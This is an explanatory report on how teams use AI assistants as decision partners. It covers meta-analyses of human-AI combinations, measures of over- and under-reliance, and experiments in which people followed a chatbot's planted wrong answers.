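# Using AI Assistants as Decision Partners in Teams, and the Risks of Over-reliance

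## What it means to decide with an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot, is a conversational system that uses a large language model to respond to questions and documents. Teams now use these assistants when they choose whom to hire, diagnose a patient, forecast a price or develop a product. In most of these cases people still make the decision, so the outcome depends on both the quality of the assistant's advice and how people use it. People over-rely on an assistant when they accept its advice when it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject advice that is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described these errors as the misuse and disuse of automation, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models.

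### Where an assistant enters a hiring decision

A panel of three people has interviewed four candidates for an analyst's post and must recommend one. Before they meet, one member uses an assistant to gather facts, uploading the applications and asking for a table that compares each candidate's experience with the job description. If the table leaves out a candidate's two years in a similar job, or credits her with a certificate she does not hold, it can influence the discussion as much as an opinion would. The panel may not think of the table as advice, since making it looks like clerical work.

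A member can also ask directly which candidate is best. If the panel already leans towards one person, it can ask for the strongest case against that person. The assistant then serves as a devil's advocate, whose role is to argue against the option the group favours.

During a meeting, an assistant can act as a facilitator, managing the discussion without recommending a choice. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built one for a hiring task. It followed the panel's text chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a member who had gone quiet, or raise an alternative when the panel seemed to agree too quickly. The researchers withheld the candidates' ratings from it, so it did not know the right choice.

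Drafting the recommendation comes last, and the draft can shape the decision too. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a product marketer at Anthropic who asked Claude to turn a slightly tense thread of more than 15 messages into a document for customers. The first draft took about two minutes. The marketer then noticed that Claude had worked from a truncated thread, which had skewed the framing, and went through four versions in about 45 minutes before sending the document to the product lead for review. This is a company's favourable account of its own product, but it describes a fault that a hiring panel could easily miss. When an assistant sees only part of an exchange, its draft can give an argument the wrong weight even if every sentence is accurate.

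### Private and shared assistants

Panel members can each use an assistant privately, or the whole panel can use one in a shared workspace. Until recently, most people could use assistants only privately, but the main suppliers now sell both kinds.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, puts Claude into the channels of Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), everyone in a channel shares a single Claude and can see its replies, so one colleague can continue a request that another started. Administrators choose which channels and data it can reach, and its memory from the sales team's channels does not carry over to the engineers'. An optional "ambient" setting lets it post without a request, for instance to follow up on an unresolved thread that has gone quiet. Employees can also message it directly and get a private reply.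 Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread* lists turning a settled discussion into a decision document among Claude Tag's common uses. The product remains in public beta for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans.

OpenAI has tried several ways for teams to use ChatGPT together. It piloted group chats, then began winding them down on 9 July 2026 to keep the product simpler, as OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* explains. By then its business customers had "workspace agents", assistants that one employee sets up for a recurring task and colleagues can call on in a Slack channel. These became generally available on 21 May, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business*. *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company added ChatGPT Space in late September and that ChatGPT itself was coming to Slack and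 Microsoft Teams.

Microsoft's equivalent is Copilot Workspaces, a shared space for a team and its assistant. Microsoft (2026) gave early-access customers new features there in November, including one that points out unresolved items, and planned a worldwide release for December. Copilot users can also turn a private conversation into a group chat and choose which messages to include.

The distinction matters to a panel because, with that last option, colleagues who receive selected messages may see the assistant's favourable answer about a candidate without the leading question that produced it. Also, if three members privately ask the same model who is best, they may arrive with what looks like three opinions but is closer to one. With a shared assistant, everyone can correct the answer, but everyone also reads it at the same time, perhaps before some of them have formed a view. Córdova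 and colleagues expected the choice to affect who speaks up, and they cite earlier research in which private prompts to quiet members worked better than public ones.

### Advice, trust and reliance

Researchers usually study this kind of advice using a framework called the judge-advisor system. The judge makes the decision and is responsible for it, while the advisor offers a view. In the typical experiment, the judge answers a question alone, sees the advice, then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. When the advisor is an AI system, the judge is a person, and reliance refers to whether that person accepts, adapts or rejects the advice.

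*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that compared people's reliance with the right answer. In 20 of them, people gave a first answer, saw the advice, and then gave a final answer. Without a first answer, nobody can tell whether the advice changed anything. A panel member who opens the assistant before reading the applications leaves no record of a first answer, and much everyday use is probably like this.

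The framework fits some of the assistant's roles better than others. An opinion about the best candidate is plainly advice, while a fact table or a draft contains advice that the reader has to notice before accepting or rejecting it. An assistant acting as a facilitator gives no advice, so researchers have to judge it by whether the group decides better.

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the assistant will help when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is behaviour. Researchers often measure trust with questionnaires, but people can rely on an assistant they don't trust. A panel member may distrust the assistant and still accept its shortlist because there are 200 applications and one afternoon to read them. Ibrahim and colleagues name saving time and reducing workload among the motives that lead people to rely on a system regardless of trust. Another member may report high trust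 only because the assistant keeps agreeing with her, a case that Raees and Papangelis also raise. A survey in which staff say they trust the assistant therefore does not show whether they follow it when it is wrong, so an experiment has to measure trust and reliance separately.

Trust calibration means matching trust in the assistant to how often it is right on the kind of question at hand. An assistant might be very good at checking whether candidates meet the formal requirements but poor at predicting who will stay in the job for three years. A team member with well-calibrated trust would rely on its checks but question its predictions.

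Two tendencies pull people away from this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can affect professionals as well as novices. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid a system after seeing it make a mistake, even where its advice is accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues think chatbots make over-reliance especially likely, since a chatbot can state an invented fact as fluently and confidently as a true one. They also stress that people seldom over-rely on purpose, which is a reason to doubt that telling staff to "be careful" will do much.

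### One hundred decisions, counted

Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. It can be measured by counting. In an invented example, a panel member screens 100 applications and decides whether to invite each applicant to interview. The answer is always yes or no, and the right one later becomes known. For each application, she records her own answer, sees the AI's, and then makes a final decision. Her own initial answers are right in 70 cases and the AI's in 80.

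| AI's advice | Her first answer | Cases | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | Keeps her answer | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 22 | Switches to the AI's answer in 11 | 11 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | Gives up her answer in 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | | **75** |

Her score rises from 70 to 75 because she gains 11 right answers from the AI and loses 6 of her own. This is augmentation, which means a person with AI does better than the person alone. It falls short of synergy, which requires the two together to beat whichever of them does better alone. The AI alone scores 80, so she would have done better to copy its answer every time. Researchers who pooled 106 experiments tested for both augmentation and synergy.

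If she had accepted all 22 of the AI's corrections and kept all 12 of her own right answers, she would have scored 58 + 22 + 12 = 92. She could not have gained the other 8 points because both she and the AI had those cases wrong. The gap between 75 and 92 comes from her mistakes about whom to believe. Under-reliance accounts for 11 of those 17 lost points and over-reliance for 6, so a manager who worried only about staff trusting the AI too readily would miss the larger part of the loss.

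The same behaviour yields different rates depending on the denominator. In the older way of counting, the over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the person ends up agreeing with, here 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that she ends up rejecting, here 11 of 80, or about 14%. She looks badly over-reliant by these figures, although in 8 of the 14 cases she had the wrong answer before the AI gave any advice, and it is hard to blame the AI for those.

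Schemmer and colleagues proposed a narrower count in 2023, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 experiments. It leaves out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. It has two parts: relative AI reliance, the share of her wrong answers that she corrects when the AI is right (11 of 22), and relative self-reliance, the share of her right answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong (6 of 12). Both are 50%. She switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong, so her choices show no ability to tell good advice from bad. A coin toss at each disagreement would on average have given the same score of 75. Her score rose only because the AI was right more often than she was when they disagreed.

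Simpler measures don't show this. Her final answer matches the AI's in 83 cases out of 100, but a careful user and a careless one could both have that agreement rate. Accuracy is no better as a guide, because if she had accepted every AI answer, she would have scored 80 and looked more competent, with a relative self-reliance of zero.

The AI is also right 80% of the time only on average. Its answer is right in 58 of the 66 cases (88%) where she and the AI agree at the outset, but in only 22 of the 34 (65%) where they disagree. Someone who knew only the 80% figure would overestimate the AI's accuracy in the disagreements, which are the cases where there is something to decide.

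To pass 80, she would have to handle those 34 disagreements better. If she still followed 6 pieces of wrong advice, she would need to accept at least 17 of the 22 pieces of right advice. If she still accepted only 11 pieces of right advice, she would need to reject all 12 pieces of wrong advice.

Real decisions are seldom this easy to score. An employer does not usually learn how the rejected applicants would have performed. A chatbot's answer may be right in eight claims and wrong in two, so accepting or rejecting it whole makes little sense. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed these measures mostly on tasks with a fixed right answer and have done little to adapt them to generated text. Twenty of their 22 experiments tested novices or paid online participants, and seven used simulated AI advice. The rates are still the best available way to define over-reliance, but any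 particular percentage applies only to the people, task and system studied.

### How groups go wrong without AI

The screening example has one judge. A panel has three, and groups have troubles of their own, which an assistant may ease or aggravate.

The best-documented problem with group decisions is that groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows. This is partly a matter of probability. If each of three members has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all three know has about a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Suppose everybody on a hiring panel saw one candidate give a lively interview, but the evidence for a better candidate is split among a reference that one member read, a work sample that another marked and a project that the third remembers. The panel will tend to discuss the interview. Psychologists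 reproduce this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that each member holds privately. Córdova and colleagues attribute it partly to overload, since it is hard to keep many attributes of several candidates in mind at once.

Unequal participation makes it even harder for a team to pool what its members know. When one or two people do most of the talking, quieter members don't share what they know, and nobody else can tell that anything is missing. Córdova and colleagues give the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of how much harm this failure can do. The commission that investigated the attacks found that different agencies each held clues to the plot, and that a culture of restricting information kept any one agency from putting them together.

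Groups also agree too early. One candidate becomes the favourite, perhaps because the most senior person spoke first, and the panel settles on them before weighing the others. A member who knows something that counts against the favourite then has to disrupt the agreement to mention it, and many will stay quiet. An assistant that opens the meeting by recommending a candidate could have the same effect, and some of the panel may already have asked it in private and heard the same name.

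## Do people with AI outperform the better of the two? Evidence from 106 experiments

In the invented screening example, the panel member scored higher with the AI's help than alone, but lower than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, combines the results of 106 experiments and shows the same pattern on average. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

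### How the researchers compared the experiments

The researchers searched three academic databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 met their criteria. Each had to report an original experiment that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. This excluded the many studies that never test the AI alone, as well as tasks that either people or AI cannot do alone. The 74 papers described 106 experiments. Many of these had several conditions or performance measures, so they yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

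On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The difference was -0.23 (95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07) in Hedges' g, which the researchers used to put accuracy, error rates and quality on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the combination would be 2.3 points less accurate.

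People working with AI outperformed people alone, with an effect size of +0.64, or 6.4 points on the same task. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. This gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers found signs that journals favoured experiments that showed a gain. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone.

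Results varied widely around these averages. People working with AI outperformed the better of the two alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that scored accuracy on decision tasks.

### When the combination won

Gains and losses in the experiments varied most with the type of task (deciding or creating something) and with whether the person or the AI was better alone.

| Comparisons | Number | Combination against the better of the two | Combination against people alone |
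|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | -0.23 | +0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | -0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | -0.54 | +0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |

In a decision task, people choose from a set of options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks was measured in only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that an AI can do the routine parts of creative work while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each answered the whole question, and the person then chose between the answers.

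Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. The combination usually beat both when the person was better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People still improved more over their own unaided scores when the AI was better (+0.74, compared with +0.40 when the person was better).

In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, people with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task, and better than either the AI or people alone on another. Participants saw a case and the AI's answer, and some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, little better than chance, and the AI was right 73% of the time. People with the AI were right 69% of the time, 4 points below what they would have scored by accepting all its answers. When the task was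 to classify images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI reached 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has misidentified one, whereas someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for overruling the AI. The figures fit this explanation. If the person's errors and the AI's had been independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Participants working with the AI achieved most of this possible improvement over the better of the two on the birds, but none of it on the reviews. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the tasks also differ in other ways.

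*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a proof by Donahue and colleagues that a person and an AI together can outperform the better of the two only if each is better on some kinds of cases. People can be better when they know something that the AI doesn't. In a property-valuation experiment in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), people working with an AI used contextual information that it lacked, and they outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On a hiring panel, that information might be a reference that nobody uploaded.

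Another way is to divide the work in advance, which only three of the 106 experiments did. In one, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of a patient and gave feedback to an AI, which then made the assessment. These assessments were right 93% of the time, against 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, a model classified the images on which it was predicted to be more reliable than a person, and people classified the rest. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. In both experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than people alone, but the combination was more accurate than either, perhaps because neither design asked the person to accept or reject the AI's final answer.

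In the remaining experiment, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote themselves (5.8). A team that lets an assistant draft its recommendation could lose quality in the same way.

### From classifiers to chatbots

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were very different from ChatGPT, which came out seven months before the search period ended. They typically gave a label or a number, and in 65 of the 370 comparisons the researchers had simulated the AI. On average, people with AI did much worse than the better of the two when the AI was a simple statistical model (-0.59), but about as well when it was a deep-learning model (-0.02). The average difference also rose from -0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023, although the 2023 figure could be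 due to chance.

These trends gave some reason to hope that the shortfall would disappear with chatbots. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports that Vaccaro expected generative AI to suit collaboration better than earlier systems because people can draft, edit and rework material with it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again beat people alone (+0.53) and again fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone (-0.35, confidence interval -0.52 to -0.18). That interval overlaps with the one from the earlier analysis, so the shortfall has not clearly grown.

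Only 54 of the 106 experiments tested the AI alone, so there is less evidence for the shortfall than the total suggests. Leaving out eight outliers reduces the shortfall to -0.20. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Since peer review takes time, most of the experiments probably used older models than those on sale in late 2026.

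In the update, unlike in 2024, experiments that divided the work between people and AI showed significantly better results, both against people alone and against the better of the two. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024, but in the update they were associated with larger gains over people alone. The researchers call these analyses exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways too.

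The averages also need caution when applied to a hiring panel. The 2024 analysis studied individuals, so it does not show what happens when three people argue about the advice. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review, also concludes that researchers have largely neglected realistic decisions. It finds that engaging with the advice affects how people rely on it, but has drawbacks. Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five that it made reliance less appropriate, and six that it had no clear effect.

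### Is the better of the two the right standard?

The argument for comparing people with AI to the better of the two is that a person can improve just by copying every answer from a more accurate AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why anyone would then involve a person at all, ethical and legal reasons aside. Outperforming people alone is an easy test. In the *Peer Review Information* that Nature Human Behaviour published for the 2024 paper, one referee observed that Google and Word pass it too. The authors had called this "weak synergy", and they renamed it "augmentation" at the referee's suggestion.

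Another referee objected to the standard itself, arguing that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions because they worry about rare but serious errors, which a comparison of average performance does not capture. Suppose a hospital checks the qualifications of 1,000 applicants. The AI alone makes 50 mistakes, five of which are accepting a forged medical licence. With a person checking its work, there are 60 mistakes because the person wrongly rejects some genuine documents, but only one forgery gets through. The combination is less accurate than the AI alone (94% against 95%), but any sensible hospital would still choose it.

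The referee was commenting on an early draft that covered 25 papers, but the objection applies equally to the final version. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted it. They suggest weighting errors by how serious they are, and they consider augmentation a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The objection assumes that people catch the serious errors, but the meta-analysis cannot show whether they do, because many of the pooled experiments recorded only overall accuracy.

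Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person involved. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, argue that an AI cannot bear responsibility for harm, so people should set the goals and sign off on consequential decisions. In their loan approval example, the AI scores the risk while a loan officer decides borderline cases and communicates the decisions. They would judge such a team on how well it balances workload and recovers from errors, as well as on its accuracy.

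This is a framework, not an experiment, and the paper acknowledges that much of the evidence comes from laboratories and small deployments. It cites the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues for the claim that teams do best when people actively question the AI's recommendations, but the meta-analysis did not compare experiments by whether people did this. Sign-off is also worth little by itself, because an officer who approves whatever the AI recommends gives the lender someone to hold responsible but does not improve its decisions.

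### What changes as the AI gets stronger

The better an AI is alone, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. If the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 100 errors and spoils 16 correct answers, raising the total to 884. If the AI is right in 980 cases, she corrects 10 errors and spoils about 20 correct answers, lowering the total to about 970, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil. To break even with the stronger AI, she could overrule no more than about 1% of its correct answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar result in a formal model, where the AI alone outperforms the person and AI together above a certain level of precision.

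The reviewer is also likely to become less careful as the AI improves. If each check takes 10 minutes, she spends an average of 50 minutes per error when the AI is wrong in one case out of five, and more than eight hours when it is wrong in one out of 50. Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that employees respond rationally by checking less, and that employers must pay more and more to prevent it. Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* adds that some organisations might reasonably prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. Because attention is hardest to sustain when errors are rare, the argument for keeping people to catch rare errors is weaker.

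People can also misjudge how much the AI's opinion adds to their own. Alex Moehring of Purdue University and collaborators found that hundreds of radiologists did no better on average with an AI's help than without it, even though the AI outperformed about three quarters of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that it was often using the same information they were. A panel member makes the same mistake if she reads a CV, hears the assistant's favourable opinion of it, and counts that opinion as a second piece of evidence. Moehring therefore thinks that a slightly weaker AI with independent information could sometimes help a team more than the most accurate one.

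Moehring also suggests letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and giving people the harder ones. This fits the 2026 update, which found better results when the work was divided. But Gonzalez and colleagues warn that an AI can fail with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, so a team would first have to check that the AI's high-confidence decisions are accurate on the team's own cases.

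Vaccaro advises organisations to run randomised experiments that compare people, AI and the combination, according to MIT Sloan. This comparison requires knowing the right answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure whether the combination is outperforming both people and AI alone while the decisions are still in progress. An employer could run the comparison on certificates, which it can verify, but could hardly do so on the choice of the best analyst.

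## Following a chatbot that is wrong: reasoning puzzles and a stock forecast

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how often people follow bad advice by giving them short puzzles and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. They planted the errors themselves so that they would know which answers were wrong. Most people who asked the chatbot for an answer accepted what it gave them, right or wrong. In a 2025 experiment, other researchers planted no errors, but executives who consulted ChatGPT about a share price still made worse forecasts than before.

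### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. All seven puzzles in the experiments had a tempting wrong answer that participants could rule out with a little arithmetic. Shaw and Nave reworded the puzzles because many people have already seen the originals.

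The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey. They could ask it anything or ignore it. If they asked about the puzzle on the screen, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It answered other questions normally.

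People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Once they asked, they adopted the chatbot's answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. The table shows how many puzzles people solved in this experiment and in the third one, which added payment and feedback.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
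| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The rise of 25 points and the fall of 15 in the first experiment cover every puzzle on which the chatbot was available, including those where people didn't open it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) wrongly presents these figures as the results when people consulted the chatbot. Among people who did consult it, the gap was much wider, with about 93% solving the puzzle after right advice and at most 20% after wrong advice.

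However, people would have made some of those errors without the chatbot. If those who asked and got a wrong answer would otherwise have done as well as people without a chatbot, they would have been right about 46 times in 100 and wrong about 54 times, mostly with the same tempting answer. After the wrong advice, they were right at most 20 times in 100, so they lost at least 26 right answers. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than one would expect from the 80% follow rate. It would be smaller still if people mainly asked about the puzzles they found hardest.

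This can only be an estimate, because participants did not record an answer before they opened the chat. The advantage of this design is that participants could choose whether to use a live assistant. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw argues that a ready-made "AI answer" is no substitute, because researchers need a live assistant to see whether people ask, what they ask and what they do with the reply.

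Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, which averaged 77%, compared with 65% among people working alone. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about 5 points higher. Confidence did not fall significantly among people for whom more of the puzzles had wrong advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, that people with AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

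### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which measured how well they did unaided. Slightly under half of them had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit. On the unaided puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%.

People did not use the chatbot more under time pressure. They opened it on 50% of the puzzles with a time limit and 54% of those without one. Shaw and Nave also found no reliable evidence that time pressure made people less selective about which of its answers they followed. But people were not very selective even with unlimited time, when those who consulted the chatbot followed 80% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones.

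The main effect was on how much people could gain from the chatbot. Among those who used it at least twice, accuracy under the time limit was 71% when the chatbot was set to be right, compared with 47% for people working without the chatbot or a time limit. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy was 12%. Some of these failures may be unfinished puzzles, because the researchers counted a timeout as a wrong answer.

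The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The others got neither payment nor feedback.

People with payment and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, which general suspicion of the chatbot would not explain. This suggests that some people who follow wrong advice could spot the error if they tried.

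But payment and feedback improved people's own reasoning too, and they still did much worse with wrong advice than alone. As the table shows, they solved 64% of puzzles without the chatbot and 46% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 19 points, compared with 12 points in the group without payment or feedback. There is no sign that incentives removed the harm, but the larger loss is not enough to conclude that they made it worse, because each person did only one puzzle unaided and the gap between right and wrong advice did not differ significantly between the groups.

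The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters to employers, who can reward good decisions more easily than they can tell a hiring panel, minutes after each choice, whether it was correct.

### Who resisted wrong advice

Trust in AI, which participants rated in a short questionnaire, was the clearest predictor of following a wrong answer. In the first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer once they had asked the chatbot. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that they followed wrong answers 3.5 times as often.

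People were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers if they scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or had a high "need for cognition" (enjoyment of thinking hard). These two findings come from the three experiments combined and are less consistent than the finding on trust. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard avoided wrong answers mostly by asking the chatbot less often. In the second, neither trait predicted whether people followed it.

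Participants filled in the questionnaires after the puzzles, so the trust scores may partly reflect what had just happened. Someone who had relied on the chatbot six times might well report trusting it. A manager should be wary of using such a questionnaire to decide who can safely work with an assistant.

### Surrender or sensible delegation?

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person hands over a limited task but still judges the result. Nave's example of offloading, as reported by Wharton Executive Education, is using a calculator to do a sum while remaining in charge of the reasoning. In surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person treats it as their own without noticing they have handed it over.

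The experiments measure the distinction between surrender and offloading only indirectly. Across all three, the researchers looked at puzzles where someone had asked the chatbot and received a wrong answer. They counted following that answer as surrender (73% of cases), and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading (20%). In the remaining 7%, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong. With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 58% and offloading rose to 37%.

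These labels describe states of mind, but the researchers inferred them only from the answers. Someone who works through the bat-and-ball puzzle, gets 10 cents, and then finds that the chatbot gives the same answer would count as having surrendered, even though she made the mistake herself. These figures would also leave out anyone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation.

The drop in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong also doesn't show that following it was unreasonable. Anyone who gives an adviser's opinion much weight will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, yet Shaw and Nave treat this contrast as the distinctive sign of surrender. A patient who follows a good doctor's prescription will occasionally be worse off, but that alone doesn't make following the doctor unreasonable.

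Whether people should follow an adviser depends on how reliable they have reason to think it is. Suppose someone solves 46% of these puzzles alone and believes that the chatbot solves 90%. If the person's errors and the chatbot's are independent, the chatbot will be right in about 91% of the cases where only one of them is. Unless the person can check the answer, they should go with the chatbot. Even at its true accuracy of 50%, it would be right in 54% of those cases. Participants had no way of knowing that someone had tampered with the chatbot, and their experience of ChatGPT outside the laboratory may have given them good reason to expect better.

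The averages in the first experiment support this defence. People solved about 51% of the puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, compared with 46% for those working alone. If people treated a chatbot's answers the same way whatever its accuracy, they would solve about 67% with one that was right 90% of the time. On the same assumption, they would do worse than people working alone only once the chatbot was wrong on almost two thirds of the puzzles.

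The argument against the participants is that they could have checked the answer. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 takes a few seconds and shows that the answer is wrong, however reliable the adviser usually is. A check is worth making when the effort it takes is smaller than the harm from the error it might prevent, multiplied by the chance of finding one. Checking these puzzles takes almost no effort, but people who earned nothing extra for being right also had almost nothing to lose, so it is hard to call their behaviour irrational.

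Shaw and Nave saw the third experiment as a way to separate the two explanations. If people followed the chatbot because they believed it was accurate, feedback should have corrected that belief and they should have stopped, but many did not. However, each person had the chatbot available for only six puzzles. Someone who consulted it on half of them would have seen one or two errors, hardly enough to change a good opinion of ChatGPT formed over months of use. A longer series would be a much better test.

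The researchers write that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice in some fields, such as risk assessment. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave agrees that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right. But people usually have to decide before they know whether it is right, so it is more practical to consider how often the AI is right on that kind of question.

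In the same conversation, Shaw describes how people might lose track of that. Someone delegates a structured task such as coding, sees good results, and gradually starts relying on the AI for questions where it is much less accurate. This failure of trust calibration seems more serious than the bat-and-ball error. The experiments did not test for it, since all seven puzzles were of the same kind.

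So the puzzles are good evidence that many people skip even a very easy check, and that having an assistant makes them more confident in the result. They are weaker evidence that people have stopped thinking or would do better to ignore the assistant.

### Executives forecast a share price

Forecasting is closer to what teams do at work than reasoning puzzles are, because nobody can check the answer at the time. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Everyone saw a recent price chart for Nvidia, the chip company whose shares had risen steeply with the demand for AI, and privately forecast the share price one month ahead (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*).

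The researchers then randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss the question with colleagues in small groups, without AI, and the other half to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast. Unlike the puzzle experiments, this study recorded each participant's first answer.

| | After consulting ChatGPT | After talking to colleagues |
|---|---|---|
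| Average change in forecast | Up about $5.11 | Down about $2.20 |
| Accuracy compared with first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts given with decimals | More common | Less common |

The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, because a forecast of $142.37 suggests a precision that nobody has about a share price a month away. The measure is imperfect because if an executive copied a figure with decimals from ChatGPT, the decimals would reflect the number's source rather than the executive's confidence. Asking executives for a range, and counting how often the price fell inside it, would have been more informative.

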